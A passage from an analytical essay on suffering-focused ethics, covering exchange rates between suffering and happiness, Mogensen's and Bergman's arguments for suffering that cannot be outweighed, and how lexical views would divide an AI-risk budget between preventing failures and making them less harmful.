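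In a related argument against Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni said that bad things are simpler to produce than good ones, because pain is bad by itself, while a good future may also need friendship, love and much else. Chi (2024), in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, concludes that the same energy might produce far more bad than good. In a comment on the post, Gloor adds that a bad future can fit more minds into the same resources, because many people would want their companions in a good future to be real minds with real memories, which takes resources. A tormented mind doesn't need such companions, and loneliness could make its life worse.

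Another commenter objected that friendship and love have equally complicated opposites in hostility and hate. The reply was that a future can be bad without these complicated opposites. Almost everyone agrees that extreme suffering is very bad even when it rests on a false belief, whereas many people would discount the joy of someone who wrongly believes that her partner loves her. This reply seems right for people who discount such joy, but it fails for a hedonist, who thinks that simple pleasure is just as valuable when it rests on an illusion.

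The argument from simplicity therefore combines a moral view about which things are good with a fact about the resources needed to make them. Both lower H in the loss formula, so neither requires a higher w. Chi also agreed with a reader that comparing the best and worst possible futures is not enough to determine how much happiness and suffering to expect.

Chi's other main argument concerns moral uncertainty. Many people think it likely that the best happiness and the worst suffering are equally important, and give some credence to suffering being more important, but hardly anyone leans toward happiness being more important. Averaging over these possibilities gives a rate above 1, but how far above depends on the method, so the argument supports some extra weight on suffering without supporting a particular number. Suppose a woman is 90% confident in a rate of 1 and 10% confident in a rate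 of 11. If she fixes the value of a unit of happiness and averages the badness of suffering, she gets a rate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. If she fixes the badness of a unit of suffering and averages the value of happiness, she gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/11 = 0.91, so the rate is 1/0.91, or about 1.1.

### The case for equal weights

In a 2012 essay, Carl Shulman compared two kinds of imaginary hardware, one designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy and the other as much pain. By symmetry, he expected the two amounts to be equal. He attributed the apparent imbalance between human pain and pleasure to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's expected number of offspring far more than a single sexual act increases it, so the pain of the injury may well exceed the pleasure of the act. Engineered minds need not share this history, and Shulman saw no obstacle to pleasures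 far more intense than any we know.

If he is right, the greater intensity of human pain is a poor guide to a future full of engineered minds. But a person could accept that a joule of energy produces equal amounts of pleasure and pain, and still hold that a unit of pain matters ten times as much morally as a unit of pleasure.

Knutsson doubts that the claim about energy has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what a unit of each is. If the unit were the smallest difference a mind can notice, engineers could build a device that registered vast numbers of tiny differences without seeming to suffer or enjoy anything very much. Knutsson also distinguishes efficiency from intensity, since the two kinds of hardware could produce equal totals even if pain could become far more intense than pleasure.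 And even if both ran equally efficiently, the kind that produces pain might be easier to build. Symmetry is only a natural first guess for someone who knows nothing about how matter produces feelings.

Evolution might also explain why some people give suffering more weight even when told that the happiness is equally intense. Caviola and colleagues suggest that natural selection favoured creatures that put avoiding harm ahead of seeking benefits, because one failure to avoid harm can be fatal. If natural selection would have given us this intuition whether or not it was correct, the intuition is weak evidence that suffering matters more.

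The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that evolution has biased us in the other direction too. It cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks our deepest bias is towards existence, because natural selection made us willing to do almost anything to stay alive. Someone with this bias will accept a great deal of suffering to go on living and may then conclude that the good in life outweighs it. The bias would directly affect the health interviews, since respondents choose between longer and shorter lives. It should have less influence on judgements about strangers in an imaginary world, where nobody's survival is at stake.

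Another reply is DiGiovanni's report that suffering still seems more important to him when he compares his own experiences, including cases where the happiness was clearly more intense. This is some evidence that intensity does not explain his view, but the remaining intuition could still reflect evolutionary bias. Showing such a bias would not establish that the correct rate is 1. The belief in equal weights also rests partly on intuition, and anyone who distrusts evolved intuitions about suffering has reason to distrust that one too.

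The evolutionary story might even be a reason to expect intense suffering in the future. If strong pain helped animals compete, it might also help digital minds in a competitive world. This is a forecast about s and, like the argument about energy, it does not change w.

### What stated trade-offs can establish

Surveys can show which exchange rates people hold, which is useful for some purposes. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that a representative government would prioritize preventing vast suffering if most voters cared more about that than about creating vast happiness. It presents this only as a claim about what such a government would do. Even if surveys found that most people had a rate of 3, the correct rate could still be 1 or 1,000.

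People's views can also change when they reflect. In two of Caviola and colleagues' experiments on whether the average or the total happiness of a population matters more, participants told to reflect gave more weight to the total than those told to follow their intuition. Nobody seems to have tested whether reflection also changes exchange rates this way.

People's answers are least reliable for the extreme suffering and happiness that matter most in the AI case. They have experienced neither extreme, and the experiment with the scale suggests that they barely adjust for a hundredfold difference in intensity.

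Percentage answers are also too coarse to measure a high rate. A participant who says that 99% of people must be happy has a rate of 99, and one who says 99.9% has a rate of 999. Few people could confidently say which they meant. In the earlier example with proportional returns, softening gets nothing at a rate of 99 and 55% of the budget at a rate of 999.

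## Is there suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh?

The formulas so far assume that a finite number w describes how a person weighs suffering against happiness. Almost half of the 99 people surveyed rejected that assumption for extreme suffering. If they are right, w is infinite for such suffering, and the critical rate doesn't apply to it.

Two recent arguments conclude that some suffering cannot be outweighed by any amount of happiness. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives this from general principles about populations. Aaron Bergman, in a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what a person would choose if she had to live through all the suffering and happiness herself.

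### Mogensen's premises

Mogensen examines the conclusion that some lives are so bad that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it or how good they are. The conclusion concerns whole lives, not moments of pain. Mogensen does not endorse it, but wants to find out what people have to believe to avoid it.

The argument has two moral premises. One is Mogensen's torture premise, that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living. This is the opposite of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, discussed by Erik Carlson and Tim Mulgan, on which a large enough population of people with such slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion people in constant agony. Many people find that conclusion hard to believe. It is the reverse of what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the "Repugnant Conclusion",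 that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

The other moral premise, the addition premise, is that enough bad lives can outweigh any group of good ones. On this premise, adding any number of excellent lives together with enough lives not worth living makes the world worse, even if each of the bad lives only just falls short of being worth living.

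Mogensen also needs three structural assumptions:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Separability: the ranking of two populations does not depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected.

Someone who adds up welfare and gives every kind of suffering a finite exchange rate must reject the torture premise. If a tortured life counts as −1,000,000 and a slightly bad life as −1, ten billion tortured lives add up to −10¹⁶, so more than 10¹⁶ slightly bad lives would be worse.

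### How the conclusion follows

According to the torture premise, some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen first shows that, if so, even a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Otherwise, by completeness, one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say 1,000. By separability, replacing a tortured life with 1,000 slightly bad ones would then never improve a population, whoever else was in it. By transitivity, ten billion such replacements would not be an improvement either, so ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the torture premise.

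These premises imply that adding a trillion blissful lives and one tortured life would make the world worse. By the addition premise, some number N of slightly bad lives would outweigh the trillion blissful ones, so adding both groups would make the world worse. One tortured life is worse than N slightly bad lives, so adding the tortured life with the blissful ones instead would be even worse. The same reasoning works for any number of blissful lives.

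A similar argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that enough slightly bad lives are at least as bad as one tortured life, and that enough happiness can outweigh any number of slightly bad lives. Then enough happiness can outweigh the tortured life. This argument depends on whether mild suffering can add up to something as bad as torture. One commenter on Bergman's essay thought it clearly could, since moderate suffering that filled the universe forever would be worse than a few hours of extreme suffering for one person.

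### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers think stories support Mogensen's conclusion directly. In Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child locked in a room in misery. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child, not to the total value of the outcome, since leaving does nothing to help her. He imagines a version in which the child is in a distant country and rescuing her would end the city's happiness only as a side effect. In that version, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports the opposite reaction to a similar case.

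The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's misery is far milder than the worst suffering, so a defender of a threshold could set it well above that level. It adds that destroying a city might be bad for reasons unrelated to the value of happy lives. It suggests starting from an empty world and asking whether to create both the happy people and the miserable one.

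Caviola and colleagues asked survey participants a similar question, using torture as the example of unhappiness. A participant who agreed with Mogensen's conclusion should have required 100% of the people to be happy, but the average answer was 76%. This suggests that most people do not find the conclusion obvious, though it does not show that the conclusion is false.

Mogensen thinks the biggest problem with treating some suffering as impossible to outweigh is that it seems to make extinction desirable. The future will almost certainly contain at least one tortured life, and on this view no number of good lives could make up for it. But he notes that a defender could set the threshold for such suffering so high that perhaps nobody will ever have a life that bad. The conclusion also only ranks outcomes, so people might have other moral reasons to preserve humanity.

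The Center for Reducing Suffering goes further. Mogensen's conclusion compares terrible lives only with good ones, so a defender could also count killing or rights violations as comparable to torture. She might expect humanity to abolish suffering, or to prevent more of it among wild animals than it causes. She can therefore accept the conclusion and still oppose extinction. But if she expects even one tortured life, she cannot oppose extinction merely because of the good lives it would prevent. In the comments, there is also doubt about whether extinction would be bad if people simply chose not to have children.

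### Rejecting a premise

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Without separability, the value of having a child today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which Parfit thought absurd.

Completeness is easier to give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many people deny that rationality requires it, although most decision theorists still want the gaps in a person's preferences to be fillable without breaking other rules. But giving it up makes little difference here, because this blocks only the step from ten billion tortured lives to one. No amount of happiness would still be enough to outweigh ten billion tortured lives, and ten billion is only one in 10¹⁸ of the expected number of future people, which an estimate cited by Mogensen puts at 10²⁸.

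People who reject the torture premise can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as total utilitarians usually do, and some philosophers do not find it repugnant. Others might say that neither the group of tortured lives nor the group of slightly bad ones is worse. But if they keep the other premises, they face a milder version of the same problem, because they must accept that once the future contains enough tortured lives, it would not be worse for all sentient life to disappear at once, however many blissful lives were also to come.

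The last option is to reject the addition premise by holding that some lives are so good that adding them justifies any number of slightly bad ones. Lexical total utilitarianism describes each life with two numbers. The first measures what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second measures more trivial pleasures and discomforts. The second number matters only when two populations have the same total for the first.

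Suppose we score each life with two numbers, add up each number across lives, and compare the second totals only when the first are tied. An excellent life is (1, 0), a slightly bad life is (0, −1) and a tortured life is (−10, 0). No number of slightly bad lives is then as bad as one tortured life, as the torture premise requires, but eleven excellent lives outweigh the tortured one. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a related theory in which an advantage in the important things takes priority only if it exceeds a minimum size.

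The addition premise also affects how we should judge the world today. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens. Many wild animals die soon after birth, and their short lives may be slightly bad. If the addition premise is true, there could be enough of these lives to outweigh everything good in human life. An optimist who rejects the premise can say that the best human lives matter more than any number of slightly bad animal lives.

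### Adding up welfare without a single number line

Bergman makes a logical claim and a moral claim in his essay. The logical claim is that total utilitarians can accept that some suffering cannot be outweighed. He lists five premises of their theory: only consequences determine what is right, only the pleasure and suffering of sentient beings matter, everyone counts equally, the value of an outcome comes from adding up welfare, and the best outcome has the most welfare. None of these premises requires welfare to behave like ordinary numbers, where enough small gains can make up for any loss.

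He proves this with a counterexample in which two numbers, S and H, describe each world. S counts instances of catastrophic suffering and is never negative, while H measures all other happiness and suffering and can be positive or negative. To combine people's welfare, one sums S and H separately. The world with the lower S is better, and H matters only if the S values are equal.

For example, three people with welfare (0, 5), (0, −2) and (1, 1,000,000) add up to a world at (1, 1,000,003). This world is worse than an empty one at (0, 0), and no amount of added happiness would change that. Yet the total is still a sum that counts everyone equally, and more happiness always improves a world if S stays the same.

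Bergman accepts that ordinary numbers work for duration and the number of people, so that fifty people enjoying a massage is 25% better than forty. He doubts that such numbers work for intensity, where a total utilitarian might say that torture is a thousand or a million times as bad as a pinprick.

The pairs also satisfy all of Mogensen's premises if a tortured life adds 1 to S and a slightly bad life subtracts 1 from H, so the premises are consistent with one another. But the counterexample does not show that any suffering is impossible to outweigh. Nothing can outweigh catastrophic suffering in Bergman's pairs because he lets S count only bad things. In lexical total utilitarianism, the first number can also count great goods, and enough of them outweigh torture. The arithmetic is almost the same in both theories, so choosing between them requires a moral judgement about whether any good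 is important enough to count in the first number alongside torture.

### The continuity axiom

Some people use expected utility theory to argue that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, she acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a utility measured in real numbers. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. Under a third, independence, adding the same chance of another outcome to both gambles does not change which one she prefers.

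The fourth axiom is continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, there must be some probability, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a gamble between A and C is as good as getting B for certain.

Suppose B is a happy life worth 100, A is the same life with one extra treat, worth 101, and C is a life of torture worth −1,000,000. A gamble between A and C is as good as B when the chance of torture is about one in a million. If the chance is any smaller, the treat is worth the risk. On a lexical view, the gamble is worse than B unless the chance of torture is zero, so even one in a trillion is too high.

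Lexical views therefore violate continuity, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not apply to them. This alone does not make them incoherent. A person with lexical preferences can still rank every gamble, and her ranking can be transitive. If it is, no series of trades that she prefers at each step can leave her worse off by her own standards. In 1954, Melvin Hausner developed a version of the theory without continuity, in which several numbers ranked by priority replace a single utility. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on LessWrong, draws on Hausner's work to argue that rationality does not require continuity.

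Accepting continuity does not rule out suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Suppose the total value of all happiness can never exceed 1 unit, while each tortured life subtracts 10. No amount of happiness then outweighs a tortured life, yet this ranking uses ordinary numbers and satisfies all four axioms. It does violate separability, because the value of making someone happy depends on how much happiness already exists.

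Rejecting continuity has odd results. EJT, a commenter on Bergman's essay, pointed out that someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would first have to work out which flavour had the smaller risk of extreme suffering. She could consider taste only if the risks were exactly equal.

Bergman accepts that even tiny risks of extreme suffering take priority. He reasons that, for a total utilitarian, a one in ten billion chance of lifelong torture plus one certain blissful life is good only if one actual lifetime of torture plus ten billion blissful lives is good. He is confident that the second combination is bad, so he rejects the first. But the same equivalence can support the conclusion that enough happiness can outweigh torture, if most people are right to accept very small risks of terrible accidents for ordinary pleasures.

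### Seventy years of torture

Bergman's moral claim is that some suffering cannot be outweighed by any amount of happiness. He asks the reader to imagine becoming a perfectly rational being who will live through every life in the world, knows exactly what every experience feels like, and cares only about its own pleasure and suffering. Since this being experiences everything, the best outcome for it is also the best outcome for a utilitarian who cares only about total pleasure and suffering.

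In one thought experiment, a being can accept 70 years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by any amount of happiness, perhaps lasting until the end of the universe. Bergman would refuse, and he thinks he would still refuse if he were perfectly rational. He adds that people who theorise about extreme suffering are usually comfortable at the time, and that people remember little of what such pain is like. He therefore gives weight to testimony from people with cluster headaches, one of whom described thinking about jumping from the top of a building.

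Bergman calls the thought experiment an intuition pump rather than a proof. One commenter would accept the deal "in a heartbeat". Another pointed out that if people find both ten billion and 10¹⁰⁰ years of bliss clearly too little, their refusal could reflect either an infinite exchange rate or an inability to grasp how long 10¹⁰⁰ years is.

Bergman answers that the imagined being has no such limits. Anyone who would refuse a deal but thinks the being would accept it has to explain what mistake they are making. But readers do have these limits, and they have to predict what the being would choose. People who barely adjust for a hundredfold difference in intensity, like Caviola and colleagues' participants, are unlikely to do better with an endless future.

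The length of the torture also seems to matter. The same commenter observed that 70 minutes feels different from 70 years, although on a lexical view based on intensity alone, no amount of happiness could outweigh either. Bergman planned to argue that extreme suffering of any duration can't be outweighed, but he became unsure whether this holds for a second or a nanosecond.

### Two sufferings that barely differ

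EJT's main objection to lexical views concerns suffering close to the threshold. Let S be the most intense suffering that happiness can outweigh, S* the least intense suffering that it cannot, and G a population good enough to outweigh S. On a lexical view, S together with G is better than an empty world, while S* together with a population a billion times as good as G is worse than an empty world. The view therefore ranks S with G above S* with the far better population, even though S* is only slightly worse than S. The second population could be better because vast numbers of people live long lives instead of dying young, or because they are relieved of severe but not extreme pain.

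*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* objects to lexical views with a case that involves only suffering. On a lexical view based on intensity, suffering above some threshold is worse than any amount of suffering below it, so it is better for a billion people to suffer just below the threshold than for one person to suffer just above it. A mugger who threatened to push one person over the threshold could demand that any number of others suffer almost as badly, and anyone who held this view would always have to agree.

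A commenter on Bergman's essay described a similar choice. In one outcome, someone suffers beyond the threshold for 70 years, and then a trillion humans and a trillion pigs live happily. In the other, the extreme suffering is an hour shorter, but all the humans and pigs live with suffering just below the threshold. Bergman admitted that the second outcome is better under the most natural version of his view, though he was not certain that this is true of every version.

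One way to avoid this is to set the threshold at a total amount of suffering, as Ord does, rather than an intensity. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* objects that once the total is close enough to the threshold, preventing someone from stepping on a Lego brick matters more than giving great joy to billions of people, because even that small pain would take the total over. Past suffering counts toward the total too, so whether a small pain is worth some ice cream today could depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago.

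Defenders of an intensity threshold can argue that suffering just below it would feel extremely different from suffering just above it. Bergman made this argument in reply to *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*. He compared making suffering milder step by step to starting at 1 and subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on. The number falls at every step but never drops below 1/2. In the same way, suffering might keep getting milder without ever becoming mild enough for happiness to outweigh.

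EJT's comment links to his paper (Thornley, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*), which explains why such gaps are not absurd. Thornley borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a soul chooses between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same small amount, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. If they are right, there might be a similar gap between a life with a debilitating harm and one with only lesser harms.

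A gap is less plausible for the intensity of pain. EJT restated his objection using the temperature of a fire, where a rise of a tiny fraction of a degree would have to take the suffering across the threshold. Another commenter agreed that pain from hot water seems to jump at around 40°C, but explained that heat receptors in the skin begin to fire at that temperature. The number of active receptors and their firing rate can still change gradually.

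A body has a finite number of pain receptors. If switching them off one at a time leads from extreme suffering to no pain, one of those steps has to cross the threshold above which no happiness can outweigh the suffering. A defender of the threshold must say either that a single receptor makes an enormous difference to how the pain feels, or that it makes a tiny difference to the feeling but an unlimited difference to its moral importance.

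Lexical views imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that a great many populations are impossible to rank. Thornley also argues in *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* that non-lexical views face a similar dilemma over small differences, so this problem gives little reason to prefer them.

### Small steps of probability

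Gaps do not answer the version of the objection that uses probabilities. It starts with S and the good population G. The first step accepts a one in 1,000 chance that the suffering will be S* instead of S, in exchange for making the good population vastly better. Each later step raises that chance by another one in 1,000 and makes the population vastly better again, so S* is certain after 1,000 steps. If every step is an improvement overall, transitivity implies that S* with the final population is better than S with G, which was already better than an empty world. Happiness has therefore outweighed S*. The size of the gap between S and S* does not matter, because each step changes the suffering only by making S* slightly more likely.

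Thornley considers a much smaller step, which increases one person's risk by 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a coin had this chance of landing heads, flipping it a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang would have less than a 10⁻⁷³ chance of producing even one head. He argues that a large enough benefit to enough other people can surely make up for such a small increase in risk. But he proves that no transitive ranking of risky choices can satisfy this principle together with four others that also seem compelling.

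A lexical view can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting at least one of the steps. Bergman's position implies rejecting the first, because that step makes extreme suffering slightly more likely. This is consistent, but it means that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ risk of extreme suffering matters more than any benefit to any number of people, which is harder to accept than refusing guaranteed torture.

Another reply is that the threshold is vague. Thomas (2016) argues in *Topics in population ethics* that some impossibility theorems have little more force than a sorites argument, like the one that removes grains of sand one at a time to "prove" that a single grain is still a heap. Similarly, there may be no exact point at which suffering becomes impossible to outweigh. This could explain why nobody can find the threshold, even if one extra receptor never seems to matter. Vagueness helps less with probabilities,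 because the difference between no risk and a tiny risk is not vague.

In response to these objections, Bergman wrote in the comments that he had moved "nontrivially (though certainly not all the way)" towards thinking his moral claim was wrong. He thought the claim might still hold if a small physical change near the threshold could make an enormous difference to how the suffering feels, but that a small difference would more or less disprove it. The logical claim does not depend on the size of this difference.

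EJT suggested that people who share Bergman's concern could keep continuity and use a very high exchange rate instead, such as trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to outweigh one second of a cluster headache. EJT thought this would have the same practical implications as a lexical view. The two views would differ about extremely small risks, because at any finite rate, some risk of a cluster headache is small enough to be worth taking for an ice cream.

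## How do lexical views divide the effort?

Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh severe suffering cannot simply set w to infinity in the loss formula. Every split of the budget leaves some chance of a failure that involves severe suffering, so every split would have an infinite expected loss and the formula could not rank them. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) describes the same problem for a doctor choosing among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. One has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another a 1% chance, and the third a one in 100 million chance. The third is clearly best, but if a death is infinitely bad, all three score minus infinity.

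Smith's solution is to score each outcome with several numbers in order of priority, much like Bergman's pairs, and to average each number separately over the possible outcomes. For the AI budget, the number with the highest priority is the expected amount of severe suffering:

p(x) × s(y)

Here s counts only suffering above the intensity threshold. Lost happiness and milder suffering matter only when two plans leave exactly the same expected amount of severe suffering. The formula still assumes that successes contain no severe suffering. If they contained more of it than failures do, prevention would be harmful on a lexical view.

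### Equal proportional returns

Halving either the probability of failure or the severe suffering in a failure halves the product of the two. *Defense in depth* applies this rule to human extinction. If a catastrophe has to get past several layers of protection and the chances of getting past each layer multiply, halving any one of those chances halves the total risk, however large or small that chance was.

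A split that funds both kinds of work can therefore be best only where their proportional returns are equal, a = b. The marginal condition gives the same result, because the suffering share approaches 1 as the exchange rate rises. Even an infinite weight on severe suffering does not automatically favour softening, since preventing a failure also prevents the suffering it would involve.

The condition no longer depends on the happiness at stake or on the original amount of suffering in a failure. Two people with lexical views could disagree about the amount of that suffering by a factor of a billion and still choose the same split if they agreed about the returns.

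With the constant proportional returns used earlier, softening's return of 2 is always higher than prevention's 0.5, so softening gets the whole budget. If the numbers were reversed, prevention would get it all. If the returns were equal, every split would leave the same expected amount of severe suffering. Lost happiness would then break the tie, and all the money would go to prevention.

### An example with diminishing returns

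It is more realistic to assume that proportional returns fall as the easiest opportunities run out. Suppose that

p = p₀/(1 + x) and s = s₀/(1 + 4y)

Spending the whole budget on prevention would halve the probability of failure, and spending it all on softening would cut the suffering to a fifth. The proportional returns are now a = 1/(1 + x) for prevention and b = 4/(1 + 4y) for softening. Softening's return starts at 4, compared with 1 for prevention, but falls to 0.8 if softening gets the whole budget. The first unit spent on prevention would then do more good than the last unit spent on softening.

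Setting the returns equal gives 1 + 4y = 4 × (1 + x). Since x = 1 − y, the solution is y = 0.875, so softening should get 87.5% of the budget. The table gives each quantity as a percentage of its level before any spending.

| Split | Probability of failure | Severe suffering in a failure | Expected severe suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prevention | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Half to each | 67% | 33% | 22% |
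| 87.5% to softening | 89% | 22% | 19.8% |
| All softening | 100% | 20% | 20% |

To compare this with finite exchange rates, suppose that all the suffering in a failure is above the threshold and that s₀/H is 0.001. At a finite rate w, softening should get money only once the suffering share passes one eighth, which is the ratio of prevention's return to softening's when prevention has the whole budget. The share reaches one eighth at w = 143. Above that rate, the marginal condition gives 1 + 4y = √(k² + 9k) − k, where k = w × s₀/H.

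| Exchange rate w | Part of the budget for softening |
|---|---|
| 143 or less | 0% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| Lexical view | 87.5% |

Under a lexical view, the split between prevention and softening depends on how productive softening is. If s = s₀/(1 + βy) and β is above 0.5, softening should get 1 − 1/(2β) of the budget. This is half at β = 1, where the two curves have the same shape. At β = 0.5 or less, the whole budget should go to prevention.

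The split also depends on the size of the budget. In the example with β = 4, softening has the advantage until it has received three quarters of the original budget, and any further money should be divided equally. A budget three quarters as large would therefore all go to softening, while a budget twice as large would give it 69%.

### Where the threshold lies

If the intensity threshold is low, s includes most of the suffering in a failure, and almost any work that makes failures milder will reduce s. If the threshold is high, s may include only the suffering in a few rare outcomes, such as sign flips.

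Suppose a failure contains, on average, 90 units of suffering from worker programs in constant moderate distress and 10 units from sign flips that cause agony. One project would halve the distress of the worker programs, and another would halve the number of sign flips. If the threshold is low enough that all the suffering counts, the first project cuts the total by 45% and the second by 5%. If only the agony counts, the first project doesn't reduce the total and the second cuts it by 50%.

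Raising the threshold can therefore move the budget in either direction. If sanity checks against sign flips take little effort, a higher threshold would make softening more productive and increase its share. But if nobody knows how to reduce the worst outcomes, a higher threshold could make the return on softening so low that prevention should get the whole budget. In both cases, the person's values would still give severe suffering absolute priority.

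A high threshold can also make some prevention useless. Suppose the chance of failure is 10%, and one failure in 100 contains severe suffering. If alignment work halves the chance of failures without severe suffering but does not affect those with it, the total chance of failure falls to about 5%. The remaining failures are then about twice as likely to contain severe suffering, so the expected amount of severe suffering is unchanged. A person with a lexical view needs to know how much prevention reduces the chance of failures that cross her threshold, since the overall chance of failure can be misleading.

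Someone might set the threshold so high that no human life has ever crossed it. She would then spend the budget on happiness and milder suffering only if she were certain that no AI could create suffering that crosses it. If there is even a slight chance that one could, the expected amount of severe suffering is above zero and still takes priority.

Duration can be part of the threshold too. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* describes Jamie Mayerfeld's view that extreme suffering has priority over any amount of mild suffering once it reaches a certain intensity and lasts a certain time. If that time were an hour, a safeguard that stopped every simulation after 50 minutes would prevent any suffering in them from gaining that priority. If the threshold depended only on intensity, the safeguard would shorten the extreme suffering, but that suffering would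 still have priority.

Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, argues that the threshold should refer to how bad an experience feels, not to its external cause, such as the temperature of a hot object. This matters especially for digital minds, which may have no equivalent of burned skin. But it makes the threshold hard to apply to them, because nobody knows how to measure what a digital mind feels.

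### Happiness requirements that rise without limit

Bergman proposes a compensation schedule, a function that gives the happiness required to outweigh suffering of each intensity. The required happiness rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold, and above the threshold no finite amount is enough. The exchange rate therefore need not jump suddenly from a modest number to infinity. He measures both suffering and happiness by physical quantities that rise with the feelings, such as the number of neurons signalling pain. This avoids defining the amount of suffering by how much it matters, which would make the schedule circular.

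As an invented example, let the threshold be an intensity of 10, and suppose it takes i/(10 − i) years of ordinary happiness to outweigh a year of suffering at intensity i. That is 1 year at an intensity of 5, 9 years at 9, and 999 years at 9.99. Suppose also that all the suffering in a failure has the same intensity, with one year of it for every 1,000 years of happiness lost. With the diminishing returns above, softening gets nothing at an intensity of 9.9, 29% of the budget at 9.99, and 70% at 9.999. Softening's share therefore approaches the lexical 87.5% before the suffering reaches the threshold.

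Bergman thinks this region just below the threshold is the radical part of his view. Some suffering there would take 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ happy lives to outweigh, and he considers the further step to infinity fairly small. He also points out that the universe can hold only so much happiness. Once the happiness required exceeds that amount, nothing that could exist would outweigh the suffering, even though the requirement is finite.

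How much suffering this covers depends on the shape of the schedule, which Bergman leaves open. Suppose the universe could hold at most 10³⁵ years of happiness. In the example, a year of suffering would require more happiness than that only if its intensity were within about 10⁻³⁴ of the threshold. If the requirement were instead 10 to the power of 1/(10 − i), it would exceed 10³⁵ years once the intensity passed about 9.97.

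A practical limit of this kind gives almost the same best split of the budget as a lexical view. If outweighing one year of suffering would take more happiness than the universe could hold, and a failure contains a million such years, the weighted suffering is at least a million times the lost happiness. The suffering share is then above 99.9999%.

*Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) describes a similar position about severe and mild suffering. If badness rises steeply enough with intensity, a single case of the worst suffering could be worse than all the mild suffering that could physically exist, although a large enough amount of mild suffering would still be worse in theory. A weaker version relies on a forecast that the future will contain so much extreme suffering that no physically possible amount of mild suffering would be as bad.

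One commenter on Bergman's essay noted that the amount of happiness his schedule requires could grow without limit and still never become infinite, for example if it rose with the square of the suffering's intensity. Another asked why anyone should accept a schedule with a threshold, and pointed out that a body's finite number of neurons limits suffering as well as happiness. Bergman answered that his schedule seemed the most natural way to connect the judgement that happiness can outweigh a paper cut with the judgement that it cannot outweigh 70 years of torture. The schedule therefore shows how a lexical view can fit together, but gives little independent reason to hold one.

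### Tiny changes in probability

Someone with a lexical view, who gives severe suffering strict priority, must reject any change that increases it in expectation, however much happiness the change would save. In the example with diminishing returns, suppose the chance of failure is 10% before any spending. Cutting softening's share of the budget from 87.5% to 70% would lower the chance of failure from 8.9% to 7.7%, but raise expected severe suffering by 2.5%. A person with a lexical view would have to refuse this change, even if the increase were only one part in a trillion.

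Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every lexical view faces this difficulty. One response is to give absolute priority to any risk above zero, but almost every action carries some tiny risk of almost anything. Another is to give priority only to outcomes that are certain. Since hardly anything is certain, the priority would almost never apply.

The remaining response is to set a cutoff and give absolute priority only to risks above it. Suppose the cutoff is 1%, and two AI projects would each do enormous good but carry a separate 0.9% risk of severe suffering. Each project is acceptable whether or not the other goes ahead, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, which is unacceptable. Huemer considers applying the cutoff to whole series of actions instead. He objects that an absolute ban on punishing the innocent would then rule out almost any criminal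 justice system, because over millions of trials even very careful courts will almost certainly convict an innocent person.

Smith's version of the cutoff builds on Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018). Someone driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend has perhaps a one in 100 million chance of causing a fatal accident. If preventing a death has absolute priority over preventing headaches, she should stay at home. Under Smith's rule, she can ignore outcomes whose probability is below the cutoff, so she may go. But Smith recognises that this makes the theory unstable, because an outcome can usually be divided into more specific ones until each is improbable enough to ignore. An AI failure, for example, could happen in a great many specific ways. He therefore proposes to define negligible risks by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by its probability. It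 is unclear how to judge what is normal for a technology without precedent.

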